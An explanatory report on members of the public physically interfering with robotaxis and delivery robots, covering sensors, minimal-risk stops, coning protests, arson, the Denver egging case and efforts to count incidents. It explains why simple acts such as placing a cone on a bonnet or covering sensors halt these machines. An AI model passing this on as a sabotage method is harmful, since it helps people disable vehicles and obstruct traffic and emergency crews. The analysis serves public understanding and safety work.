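# Cheap physical sabotage of robotaxis and street robots by members of the public

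## Embodied AI in public and the ways people interfere with it

Embodied AI means an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a car, a delivery robot or a drone. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. Sidewalk delivery robots are small wheeled boxes with a lid that bring groceries and meals at walking pace, and security robots patrol places like shopping malls. In February 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had about 3,000 robotaxis and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). In *Who we are*, the sidewalk delivery company Starship reports more than 7 million deliveries in total and around 150,000 road crossings a day.

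Robotaxis and street robots have no driver who can argue with a stranger or get out to move an obstacle, and some people have taken advantage of that. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that people had interfered with Waymo's cars, damaged them and tried to steal them. Tampering is any deliberate physical act that stops, blinds, deceives or damages a machine. Much of it requires only a person's body or an everyday object. Such simple acts can have large effects because of what the machines sense and what their engineers built them to do when the way ahead is uncertain.

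### How the machines sense and plan

Cameras record light and colour, so they are the sensors used to read signs, traffic lights and gestures. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return. Multiplying half the round-trip time by the speed of light gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse, and many such distances form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night. Radar works similarly but uses radio waves, which are less affected by rain and snow, and the shift in frequency of the returning wave also gives an object's speed. Ultrasonic sensors, such as the parking sensors on ordinary cars, measure short distances by timing the echo of sounds too high for people to hear.

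A GPS or other satellite positioning receiver computes its own location by comparing signals from several satellites. The result is often too coarse to place a car in the right lane, so robotaxis and street robots check it against more precise data. Waymo's system finds the car's exact position by matching live sensor data to highly detailed maps, according to Automotive Dive. Starship combines GPS with computer vision, and maps an area's pavements and crossing points before its robots start work there.

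Waymo's current hardware has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views all around the car, plus microphones that pick up sirens (Waymo, 2024). A Starship robot weighs about 38 kilograms empty and carries 12 cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Some other delivery robots also use lidar, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mobile Robots Use Machine Vision to Deliver Food*.

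Combining these signals is called sensor fusion. Short-range lidar, for example, can add an accurate distance to an object in a camera's image. Waymo (2026) relies on lidar and radar when something limits a camera's view, and builds cleaning systems into the cameras to deal with raindrops, road grime and ice. Engineers designed this redundancy for weather and wear. It may well also help when someone dirties a lens on purpose, but that needs separate testing.

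Software then labels the objects around the machine, predicts where each will go, picks a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes, many times a second. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies much of the industry's vocabulary, calls this work the dynamic driving task and grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4 vehicles. The system does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only within set conditions of place, weather and road type, called its operational design domain.

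### Two ways of stopping

Most stops are a normal part of driving. A car waits at a red light or behind a bus. Starship's robot slows when an object is beside it and halts when one is in front, then either steers around it or waits until the route clears. In these cases nothing has failed, and the machine continues when it can. J3016 classifies such responses as routine operation.

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a driverless vehicle enters when it cannot safely continue its trip. Under J3016, a Level 4 vehicle enters this state after a failure that affects the driving or when it exits its operational design domain. In one of the standard's examples, a car suffers a failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, steers to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The standard also allows a car to simply stop in its current path. Waymo tells riders that it programs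 its cars to pull over or, if necessary, to stop in the road when that is safest.

Which of these happens depends on the cause. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged main sensor might halt at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an international standard for the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition, sets minimum requirements for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop, both of which leave the car in traffic.

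Whether a car stopped in a live lane has reached a "minimal risk condition" is disputed. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an argument that the J3016 definition is close to circular, because if a minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, every system reaches one. The article instead proposes separating the attainable condition, which is the best this particular system can reach, from the expected condition, which is the best a working system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road. If a collision with a deer knocks out important sensors and the car cannot check the path to the shoulder, stopping where it is may be the best it can do. The stop is still a failure, because a working system would have reached the shoulder.

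The article does not discuss tampering, but the distinction applies fairly well to it. Surrounding a car and covering one of its sensors can both hold up the drivers behind it. When a crowd surrounds the car, even a perfect driver could only stop in the lane, whereas a covered sensor leaves the road open, so any shortfall in the driving is due to the car itself.

A stopped vehicle can also request help from a person. In remote assistance, staff at a distance advise a vehicle or talk to its passengers, usually without steering it. The J3016 definition covers only the advice. In the standard's example, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The standard treats real-time steering or braking from a distance separately, as remote driving. Waymo's cars can send multiple-choice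 questions to staff, who can also suggest a path, according to the Arizona television station ABC15. The software can reject the suggestion.

Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026. They respond to requests from cars rather than watching particular ones. So when somebody interferes with a robotaxi, people at the company will often learn of it only after the software flags a problem or the passenger calls.

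Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. In letters to the US senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) ruled out any remote driving of its trucks, while Tesla said it allows staff to take direct control at low speed as a last resort. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from Markey's office, found that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often staff step in, so it is hard to say how much work the humans do. The report also cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This case is evidence against all the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. If the connection fails, the cars are often built to go into a minimal risk condition.

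### Why they give way to people, cones and officers

Engineers deciding how a car should act when it is uncertain must weigh a needless stop, which usually wastes a few minutes, against a failure to stop, which can kill someone. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects cases of the second error, including one in which a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car braked and stopped, but its software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the car pulled over to the side of the road with the person underneath.

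A robotaxi must understand what cones, tape and hand signals mean, as well as avoid collisions. If it treated the yellow tape at an emergency scene only as an obstacle, it could drive straight through, because the tape is flimsy. Robotaxis have dragged such tape down the street along with downed power lines, and one drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Koopman and Widen also warn that a system trained on too few people in yellow clothing might fail to recognise a construction worker directing traffic. Developers therefore put a good deal of work into handling these signals. Waymo (2023) described preparing its software for handheld signs, cones of all colours and sizes, and roadworks where the proper signs are missing. Its cars met an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles.

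The law encourages the same behaviour. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's transport regulator, Waymo undertakes to design its cars so that they can comply with federal, state and local law where they operate. Koopman and Widen argue that such cars must obey the law even where breaking a rule might look harmless on average. They give the example of a car that rolls through stop signs whenever the junction seems clear. Even if a study showed that this reduced rear-end collisions, people would still regard it as automated lawbreaking, and the maker would risk liability if the car hit a pedestrian its sensors had missed.

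None of these signals comes with proof of who gave it. Human drivers do not ask who put out a cone either, which is normally sensible because road crews work in a hurry. Under J3016, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign does not become a remote driver, because the officer has only created conditions that the car senses. The same applies to anyone else on the pavement who influences a car in this way.

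Koopman and Widen stress that stopping also causes problems. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, later rising to 74, and many such cases involve a car that has immobilised itself to avoid the risk of a crash.

The central difficulty is that the rule protecting bystanders from the machine also lets a bystander keep it from moving. A weaker rule would endanger people who are only crossing the road or have fallen in it, because the machine cannot reliably tell them from someone who means to stop it. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) anticipated this problem in *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, a review of how drivers and pedestrians interpret each other's behavior. They noted that people might step in front of a driverless car to make it stop or change its route.

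### Four kinds of tampering, and who does it

Blocking means keeping a machine from moving by putting a person or an object in its way. The Los Angeles Times reported that in October 2024 two pedestrians stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the passenger's phone number. Discussions of vandalism can overlook cases like this, where people block the car to harass the passenger. Waymo's cars can play a spoken alert to a person blocking them, but this only helps if the person is willing to move.

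Occlusion is covering or dirtying a sensor to block some or all of its view, as when somebody throws a coat over a delivery robot. Spoofing is presenting a false signal that the machine treats as real. A prankster who holds up a fake stop sign is trying to spoof the machine. As examples of damage, Rasouli and Tsotsos mention robots in shopping malls that people, some of them drunk, had defaced, kicked or pushed over.

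The categories overlap. A kick that breaks a camera both damages the robot and blinds it. Coning, made famous by protesters in San Francisco, means stopping a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on or around it. It falls between blocking and spoofing, because a cone is both an object and a sign that the road is closed. Only deliberate interference counts as tampering. A rider told ABC15 that his Waymo got stuck in fast traffic because of cones in its lane, but nobody was trying to stop it. A pedestrian who makes a car wait by stepping onto a crossing isn't tampering either.

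The people who interfere with these machines are members of the public with no inside access or special skill. They include protesters who want robotaxis off the streets, pranksters with friends watching, passers-by who have lost their temper, thieves, and children who want to see whether the robot will stop. Thieves may want the machine's contents or the machine itself. In January 2025, a man in downtown Los Angeles got into the driver's seat of a Waymo and tried to drive it away, but police stopped him.

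Breaking into a vehicle's software or data links takes skill and is a different problem from physical sabotage, with different defences. Researchers also compute adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. This is mostly a separate problem too, although a fake roadside sign can look like a crude version of their work.

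## Reported incidents with robotaxis and street robots

### Coning in San Francisco, July 2023

Coning became famous in July 2023, when a small group of San Franciscans spent a week stopping robotaxis with traffic cones and posting the results online. The group, Safe Street Rebel, is anonymous and campaigns against the dominance of cars and for cycling, walking and public transport. It had used street theatre before. According to Mission Local (2023), in 2022 its members blocked cars parked in bike lanes and displayed signs apologising for taking just a minute, like the notes drivers leave on windscreens.

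The group timed its cone protest to a California Public Utilities Commission vote due on 13 July, which would decide whether Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, could expand their services across the city and around the clock. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reproduced the group's post announcing a "Week of Cone". The post rejected the companies' promise to reduce traffic and collisions, and accused the cars of blocking buses and emergency vehicles, adding to congestion and putting the city under surveillance.

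City officials were making part of the same complaint. The emergency services were keeping a tally of incidents, and Taylor reported another 12 involving the city's transport agency between September 2022 and March 2023. The group also objected to companies using the city as a testing ground, according to an NPR report that KQED published as *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). Manissa Maharawal, an academic who has studied San Francisco's protests against technology companies, placed this in a local tradition that includes activists blocking Google's private commuter buses and people throwing rental scooters into the bay. In her view, residents have had very little say each time a company decided to try something out in the city.

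A Mission Local reporter went out with four members on Saturday 8 July, the fourth night of the campaign. The members stopped one Waymo and two Cruise cars. Some passers-by cheered, including an older pedestrian who said he wanted a man driving. However, the reporter described opinion in the city as polarised.

The group's rules were to leave cars with passengers alone and to avoid bus stops and cars in the middle of a junction, so that the protest would be "provocative" without being disruptive. Members also said they never took a cone that was marking a real hazard. The rules may well have been sincere, but they were hard to keep. Members went up to a Waymo whose windows were too dark to see through and found a woman inside, who swore at them. They then agreed to call out when they were sure a car was empty. Two of the cars they stopped came to rest in the middle of a street. A reader pointed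 out in a comment under the article that road crews often use cones to mark hazards a passer-by would not notice, such as something overhead.

The city's transport agency might have been an ally, but it repeated its worries about disabled robotaxis getting in the way of buses and emergency crews, and said it did not endorse any action that might disable more of them. This is probably the most awkward objection to the campaign, because the group was protesting against robotaxis blocking the street, and disabling them caused more of that.

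The effect on service was small. On their busiest night that week the members stopped about ten vehicles, and they noticed that they had stopped the same Cruise car more than once. NPR put the fleets at about 100 Waymos on the road at any time and 300 Cruise cars at night, so even ten different cars would have been one in forty. A Cruise spokesperson likewise told Taylor that the protest had had little impact on its fleet. The protest did make some work for the companies, because a stopped car stayed where it was until somebody came and removed the cone.

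Four days after the announcement, one of the group's posts had about 4.6 million views, and some 35 news outlets had asked for interviews. Members took turns giving them and turned down Fox News twice. An organiser told NPR that they had wanted a funny image of an ordinary cone disabling a car with billions of dollars behind it. The campaign's purpose was therefore to get footage, and the number of cars disabled mattered much less.

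Mission Local's explanation of why the cars stopped differs from the group's guess, which the security writer Bruce Schneier repeated in a blog post, *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023). Neither company answered NPR's question about the cause. Waymo told Mission Local that the group misunderstood how its cars worked, but did not elaborate.

Waymo called the protest vandalism that encouraged unsafe and disrespectful behaviour on the roads, and said it would notify the police of any interference. Cruise said the protesters were getting in the way of free rides for late-night workers and deliveries to people short of food, and risked causing congestion for residents.

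The commission voted in August, later than planned, and approved the expansion three to one. Members of the group kept going out at night with cones afterwards. Cruise left the city's streets that autumn for a reason unrelated to the group. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) reports that officials suspended the company's licence in October, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet and the company had not been open enough with officials about the incident.

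### Cars set on fire in San Francisco and Los Angeles

Mollman mainly reported on a much more violent event. On the night of 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside it, and the car burned. Firefighters found graffiti on the car and heard that around ten people had taken part. The car had no riders, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo confirmed this and said it was working with local safety officials.

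Nobody claimed responsibility for the fire or explained it. Mollman thought it hard to say whether the celebrations had got out of hand or whether the crowd bore malice towards robotaxis. The videos don't settle this. One shows people cheering as somebody starts to break the windows, but a crowd in that mood might have cheered at the destruction of any car. The fire looks like a protest mostly because it happened in a city where activists had spent part of the previous summer stopping the same company's cars. The Independent, reporting on lawsuits that Waymo filed over other damage to its cars, later described the cone protests and the fire as parts of one spate of attacks. This is a fair description of what the company had to deal with, but it doesn't distinguish the motives of a planned campaign, which had a stated aim and a rule against endangering passengers, from those of a street crowd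 with fireworks.

The next well-known fires came in June 2025, when federal immigration raids in Los Angeles set off large protests and people spray-painted Waymos downtown and set them alight. The protests were not about driverless cars, and the slogans that L.A. Taco's *What Happens When a Waymo Gets Pulled Over in Los Angeles?* (2025) recorded on the cars condemned ICE, the federal immigration agency, and cheered on the Latino community. Hundreds of videos and photographs circulated, and a burning robotaxi quickly became a symbol of the protests.

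The protesters' reasons for choosing these cars are less clear than their reasons for protesting. They may have resented Waymo or seen it as part of the same system as the raids. Or they may have chosen the cars just because they were nearby, expensive and conspicuous, with no owner there to object. The painted slogans fit any of these explanations, since protesters could have painted the same ones on any vehicle.

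Waymo temporarily stopped serving the downtown area. Waymo and the scooter company Lime both declined to give Fortune (2025) a figure for the damage. A city department referred the reporter's questions to Waymo and did not know whether anyone had filed an incident report. Fortune could only cite analysts' estimates that each car cost between $150,000 and $200,000 to build and equip with sensors. That is a rough guide to the loss when a car burns out completely, though Waymo may value an ageing vehicle at less.

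The same article mentions an isolated case of vandalism to a Waymo in San Francisco at about the same time, and older incidents in which people slashed tyres or threw fireworks into cars. A couple of years earlier, a man with a hatchet chased several Cruise cars around San Francisco. Attackers sometimes give a reason. In January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying three people in San Francisco and screamed at them for giving money to a robot, according to SFist (2026), citing a New York Times report.

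### Eggs and cones in Denver, autumn 2026

In the most recent case, Waymo believes one man has stopped its Denver robotaxis about 30 times since the service opened to the public on 1 September 2026, and has thrown eggs at them. He blocks them with his own car and with traffic cones, then drives off and leaves them stuck. Police describe him as having a beard and a ponytail and driving a silver Toyota Corolla. As of 3 December, nobody had publicly identified him.

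Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* attributes the figure of 30 incidents to the police, which is slightly misleading. It relied on a police report that the Denver Post had obtained. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which excerpts a longer news report, gives the number as Waymo's own count and adds that a company investigator reported seven of the incidents to the police. The Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress explains the difference in *Robotaxi bị chặn đường, ném trứng* (2026), which drew on the Denver station 9News. The investigator had recorded 30 incidents by the same man but had authority to ask for charges over only seven. The police therefore have a detailed complaint about seven incidents. For the rest, the public has only Waymo's word, which may be reliable, since its cars film their surroundings.

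The cost is also uncertain. Each time, Waymo took the car out of service for a thorough cleaning, and nobody has reported technical damage. Stumpf wrote that the company had to pay up to $2,000 to clean the cars. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, gave a total of roughly $2,000 just after mentioning seven eggings in October. A cleaning cost about $67 if that total covers all 30 incidents, or about $290 if it covers only the seven. Stumpf's wording could just about mean $2,000 per car, or up to $60,000 altogether, but a total is the more natural reading of all three accounts. None of these figures includes the fares Waymo lost while the cars were out of service or the cost of sending someone out to each one.

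The Corolla is registered to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor. Tangermann suggested that the man might have a grudge against driverless taxis, but admitted that his motives were hazy. The guess is reasonable, because ride-hailing drivers have more to lose from robotaxis than most people. But it is based on the car's registration, and the man has said nothing in public. Calling him a "vigilante", as the headline does, assumes that he is acting for a cause.

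A Waymo spokesperson told the Denver Post that vandalism of any kind was unacceptable and that the company works with the local police. Prosecutors had not charged anyone by early December but were still collecting evidence.

VnExpress also reports that, in the same few months, Waymo's Denver cars drove past barriers at farmers' markets and nearly entered a stretch of freshly laid road. The company's cars have therefore had trouble in one city recognising both which cones to ignore and which barriers to respect.

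### Robots on the pavement

People were damaging street robots well before robotaxis were common. The best known victim is hitchBOT, which its makers sent hitchhiking to test how generous people would be to a machine. It had travelled safely through Canada, Germany and the Netherlands before somebody tore its head off in Philadelphia in 2015, during a trip across the United States. Nobody has offered a convincing reason, and the usual explanations for attacks on machines don't fit very well, because the robot had nothing to steal and no job to take from anybody. The attack is weak evidence about Americans or Philadelphia, though it is sometimes taken to reflect badly on them, because a single person in any of the other countries could have done the same.

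Two years later a security robot had a worse reception in San Francisco, where the San Francisco SPCA, an animal welfare charity, had hired it from the Californian company Knightscope to deter crime around its building. Homeless people were camping nearby, and critics accused the charity of using the robot to drive them away, which it denied. The charity's president told the San Francisco Business Times in December 2017 that within about a week of the first patrols people had covered the robot, knocked it over and smeared food on its sensors. In this report's terms, that is both occlusion and damage. The dispute is an obvious possible motive, but not a proven one. Politics mattered most for the robot's future, as the charity ended the patrols after the city told it that it needed a permit to run the robot on the pavement.

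Uber Eats introduced delivery robots made by Avride in Philadelphia in the spring of 2026. Within three weeks people had interfered with them at least twice, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). In March a pedestrian sat on one while it was making a delivery, and another person wrote a message on it asking somebody to destroy it. About two weeks later, around midnight on a Saturday, somebody kicked a robot over in the city centre. Security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley recorded the kick.

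Uber did not say why the robot was still out two hours after the end of its scheduled day, and the newspaper could not reach Avride. The police were not investigating either incident. No one reported what the two incidents cost. The robots are worth about $10,000 each, but a robot on its side is not necessarily broken.

The Inquirer found some suspicion of the robots, and one passer-by called them police surveillance machines. The newspaper found no proof that Philadelphia's robots work with the police, but noted that other companies have given law enforcement footage from similar machines, so the worry has some basis. People also have ordinary reasons to dislike sharing a pavement with the robots. In Chicago, one from a different manufacturer, Serve, had shattered a glass bus shelter. No one knows whether the person who kicked the robot at midnight had any of these concerns.

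The Inquirer jokingly presented the story as a sequel to hitchBOT, in a city it described as known for "murdering" robots. This is weak evidence that the city is unusually hostile to robots, because Uber Eats was by then making robot deliveries in a dozen cities, and a kick in Dallas or Jersey City, where reporters had no similar story to recall, might not have made the news.

### What a case report can establish

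Reports of this kind are good evidence that an incident happened, and nobody seriously doubts the ones in Denver and Chinatown. The Denver file contains photographs and video from the cars, and a description of the suspect and the car he drove. In Chinatown, firefighters were at the scene, the company issued a statement, and there are several independent videos.

Safe Street Rebel explained its motives at length to reporters who could question it, and the man who punched the windows of an occupied Waymo shouted his reason. In the other incidents, the motive is inferred from a slogan, a car registration or a nearby dispute. The stated motives probably make tampering look more political than it is, because people with a cause have a reason to talk to journalists, whereas someone who kicks a robot on the way home from a bar has none.

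The companies know what these incidents cost them but publish few figures. The $2,000 in the Denver case is the only sum in any of these cases that comes from the company concerned, and it is ambiguous. Companies also have an interest in playing down their losses in some cases and showing them in others. Cruise wanted to show in 2023 that protesters could not disrupt its service, whereas Waymo wanted the Denver authorities to accept that it had suffered a loss.

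Tampering can go unreported for months, so case reports give almost no indication of how common it is. If the company's count is right, about 30 incidents took place in central Denver over nearly three months. The national press picked up the story only in the last week of November, after journalists had seen a police report that covered seven of the incidents. The press might never have covered them if the investigator had not gone to the police.

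In June 2018, when Waymo still had backup drivers in its cars, a man in a PT Cruiser harassed two of them in Chandler, Arizona, making faces and gestures and swerving between lanes. He had done something similar in nearby Tempe a week before. Phoenix New Times learned of the case from police reports. A Waymo car had filmed the episode, and the company showed the video to an officer but would not give the police a copy.

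In the early afternoon of Saturday 11 July 2026, a bystander filmed a shirtless man attacking a Waymo on Sunset Boulevard in East Hollywood. Police arrested a man on suspicion of vandalism, as MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reported two days later. By the next day the video had gone viral and reached Kotaku, a video game site, where Gach's *Shirtless Man Starts Butlerian Jihad Against Waymo In East Hollywood* (2026) likened it to a scene from the game *Cyberpunk 2077* and, in the headline, to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

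The single attack in Hollywood became widely known in days, while the 30 incidents the Denver man is suspected of took months. The difference is who filmed them. Bystanders can publish their videos whenever they want. These videos are more likely to exist where there are crowds and daylight, and more likely to spread if the scene is violent or funny. Someone who stands in front of a robotaxi for a minute on an empty street and then leaves causes no damage and draws no audience. The car's cameras will often have recorded the incident, but that footage belongs to the company.

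Video also makes a single event look like many. Millions of people saw Safe Street Rebel's posts, but the campaign stopped only three cars on the night a reporter came along. The hundreds of clips from Los Angeles all show one stretch of one street. Anyone who judged how common these acts are by what appears on their phone would greatly overestimate the number of fires and might never hear of the man in the PT Cruiser. Nearly all of the footage and reporting also comes from a few American cities, so it doesn't show how people treat these machines in other countries.

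## Counts and field studies: how often it happens

Measuring how often people tamper with robotaxis and street robots requires a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or deliveries made, for the same machines over the same period. Public sources rarely include both. The largest official collections track crashes, and much tampering doesn't involve a crash.

### Crash reports

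The oldest collection is in California, where companies testing self-driving cars have ten days to report any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had received 915 of these reports by 9 January 2026. The companies, not the police, write the reports, and a company representative certifies each one under penalty of perjury.

In March 2018, Insurance Journal (2018) cited a Los Angeles Times finding that two of the six reports filed so far that year involved a person attacking the car. Both incidents involved General Motors cars in San Francisco in January. In one, a shouting man ran across the road and struck the car, damaging a taillight. In the other, a taxi driver got out and slapped a window of the car, which a person was driving at the time. Six reports are far too few to support a rate.

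Nobody appears to have published the same count for the full set. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the material for one when they downloaded 970 California reports, dated from October 2014 to March 2026, for *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*. They had a language model answer 25 questions about each report, then used fixed rules to sort the reports into eight kinds of scenario. The most common, with 266 cases, was a vehicle running into the back of a stopped self-driving car. The scenarios don't include deliberate acts, and the questions didn't cover intent.

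Their figures still give a rough upper limit on attacks by people on foot. The other party was a pedestrian in three of the 970 reports and unknown in 46. If those labels are right, somebody on foot attacked the car in at most 49 reports, or about 5%, and probably in far fewer. The limit doesn't cover people in vehicles, such as the taxi driver, whom the model may well have labelled as a vehicle. The other road user is blamed in 83% of the reports, but that group would include both a driver who was looking at a phone and one who swerved at the car on purpose.

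The national records have similar limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators to report crashes since 2021. Operators reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing.

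Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reviewed the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The 1,692 records included many updates and duplicates, since General Motors and Cruise both had to report every Cruise crash. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving or weren't really crashes, and two with no usable description, which left 736.

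The study aimed to determine whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, so that Waymo's cars could be compared fairly with human drivers. Its crash types are the usual ones, such as front-to-rear and sideswipe, and again none covers deliberate acts. Its count of 39 incidents involving contact with a pedestrian does not separate cars that hit people from people who hit cars, and the second group would include both someone who stumbled into a door and someone who kicked it.

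Someone could code the descriptions for intent, but the results would be incomplete. Nearly all the descriptions have some text blacked out, and companies redacted some of them completely.

A rule change has since made the federal data less useful for counting attacks. NHTSA at first required companies to report any physical contact with the car, however slight. Since 16 June 2025 it has applied damage thresholds closer to those for ordinary police reports. This is sensible for comparing crash rates, because it removes hundreds of scrapes that a human driver would never report. But a slap or a kick usually does little damage, so many small attacks will no longer appear in the data. A count of attacks that spans that date could therefore fall even if people's behavior had not changed.

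### Stops that leave no damage

State and federal crash records don't cover a robotaxi that halts because of a cone on its bonnet, since it hasn't collided with anything and usually has no damage. The cone campaign of July 2023, the best known case of tampering with robotaxis, could have gone on for a year without appearing in either set of records.

The California State Assembly briefing says that such immobilisations had become common, yet the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news. San Francisco's county transportation authority had the same problem in January 2023, when it used 911 calls to estimate how often robotaxis stopped unexpectedly. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most of the stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses wouldn't think of calling 911 about a parked car. Those stops were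 mostly the cars' own failures. Stops that passers-by cause on purpose are probably even harder to count this way, because the main witness is the person responsible.

California has started to close the gap in the data. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted on 28 April, that require companies to report immobilisations and miles travelled. For each immobilisation, a company must state how long the car was stuck, what staff tried before a person took over the driving, and whether the car was in the way of an emergency vehicle. Some provisions take effect in stages.

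These reports will help, but they won't amount to a count of tampering. The details listed in the briefing do not include the cause. The briefing gives two examples of immobilisation, the cone protests and a power cut in December 2025 that put out San Francisco's traffic lights and left Waymo's cars stopped in the road. The two could look much alike in the data. The definition is also narrow. It covers a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane that somebody must retrieve or drive away, on the spot or remotely. If a man stands in front of a robotaxi and then leaves, the car drives on and the company has nothing to report. The same probably applies when somebody lifts a cone off and the car resumes its trip by itself.

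### Police and company counts

Police logs can include acts that never become crash reports. Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* reports that police in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo tested its cars, had recorded more than 20 incidents by late 2018. People had thrown rocks at the cars, punctured a tyre, swerved towards them and, in one case, pointed a gun. The figure came from the Arizona Republic, and The New York Times had made it famous. Stern wrote that Waymo had been testing there for a couple of years, which implies a little under one recorded incident a month.

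That rate comes from one town and one small fleet whose cars all had backup drivers. The drivers could call the police, so the log may be fairly complete for the worst incidents. Stern expected people to bother the cars more once nobody was inside, which is plausible, but the Chandler log can't confirm it. Removing the driver also removes the person most likely to call the police. In the recent Denver case, a police log would include less than a quarter of the incidents that Waymo counted. The number of incidents is a poor guide to the number of people involved, since Waymo suspects one man in Denver of causing them at a rate that would match the whole Chandler log in about two months.

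Kiwibot, a start-up whose delivery robots worked on the Berkeley campus of the University of California, is the only company here with counts of both vandalism and total deliveries. Its chief executive, Felipe Chavez, said that about 1,600 of its first 80,000 deliveries involved vandalism, as Wilkins reported in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*. That is about 2% of deliveries.

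This is a high rate with little explanation. Both numbers are round, and Chavez's figure doesn't separate robots that people pushed over from those they smashed. The cost of the damage is also unknown. Wilkins mentions that each robot cost $2,500, but multiplying that by 1,600 would assume that every incident destroyed a robot.

The Kiwibot rate can't be compared with a rate per mile, because nobody has said how far the robots went. Converting it requires the average length of a delivery, and it isn't obvious whether to include the trip back. For illustration, 2% would come to four incidents per 100 miles if the robots covered half a mile per delivery, and one if they covered two miles. Even with the right distance, the comparison would be poor, because a knee-high robot moving at walking pace among students spends nearly all its time within reach of somebody's foot, whereas a robotaxi spends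 much of its time moving in traffic. It would also be rash to apply the figure to other delivery robots. For Starship's 7 million deliveries, it would imply 140,000 incidents of vandalism.

Wilkins argues that hostility toward delivery robots has, if anything, grown since then, and lists recent attacks in Sheffield, Leeds, Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But he also says that thousands more robots are now on the streets. With that many more robots, the number of attacks would rise even if each robot's risk of being attacked stayed the same or fell somewhat.

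### Waymo's miles and the missing numerator

Waymo has the best-documented mileage of any robotaxi company. It voluntarily publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver and updates the figures in step with the federal crash reports, according to its safety page. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, and Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data.

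Waymo's driverless cars covered about 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. In California alone, they drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. The total is certainly much larger by now. The company had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and has opened in more cities since, including Denver.

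Crash rates are easy to calculate with a denominator like this. Teoh and colleagues found 64 crashes that were at least possibly serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06. Calculating a tampering rate would require a count of how often people blocked, covered, deceived or damaged Waymo cars over those miles. Waymo hasn't published one, though its Denver count shows that it has at least part of the data.

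Hours spent in busy areas might be a better measure of exposure than miles, though no company seems to publish them. People are more likely to interfere with a car that is stopped or moving slowly on a crowded street than with one on a fast road, and a blocked car covers no distance. Only 32.3 million of the 61.5 million California miles were with passengers, so for nearly half the distance nobody was in the car to see interference or complain about it.

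### What people filmed themselves doing to delivery robots

Counts of vandalism leave out people who walked past or helped. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of behaviour, using videos from TikTok. In one week of November 2022, the team searched for delivery robots with the words "lost" and "why" and found 612 videos. They discarded duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes, heavily edited clips and videos that weren't in English, which left 117. Three researchers coded what the people in each video did. The team also analysed 2,067 of the comments on the videos.

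The most common reaction was to slow down or stop and stare, which happened 59 times. People changed their path 20 times to let a robot through. A robot was stuck in 14 videos, and in 13 of them a passer-by helped by pushing it, moving an obstacle or pressing the button at a crossing. Another 11 people tried to direct a robot with words or gestures.

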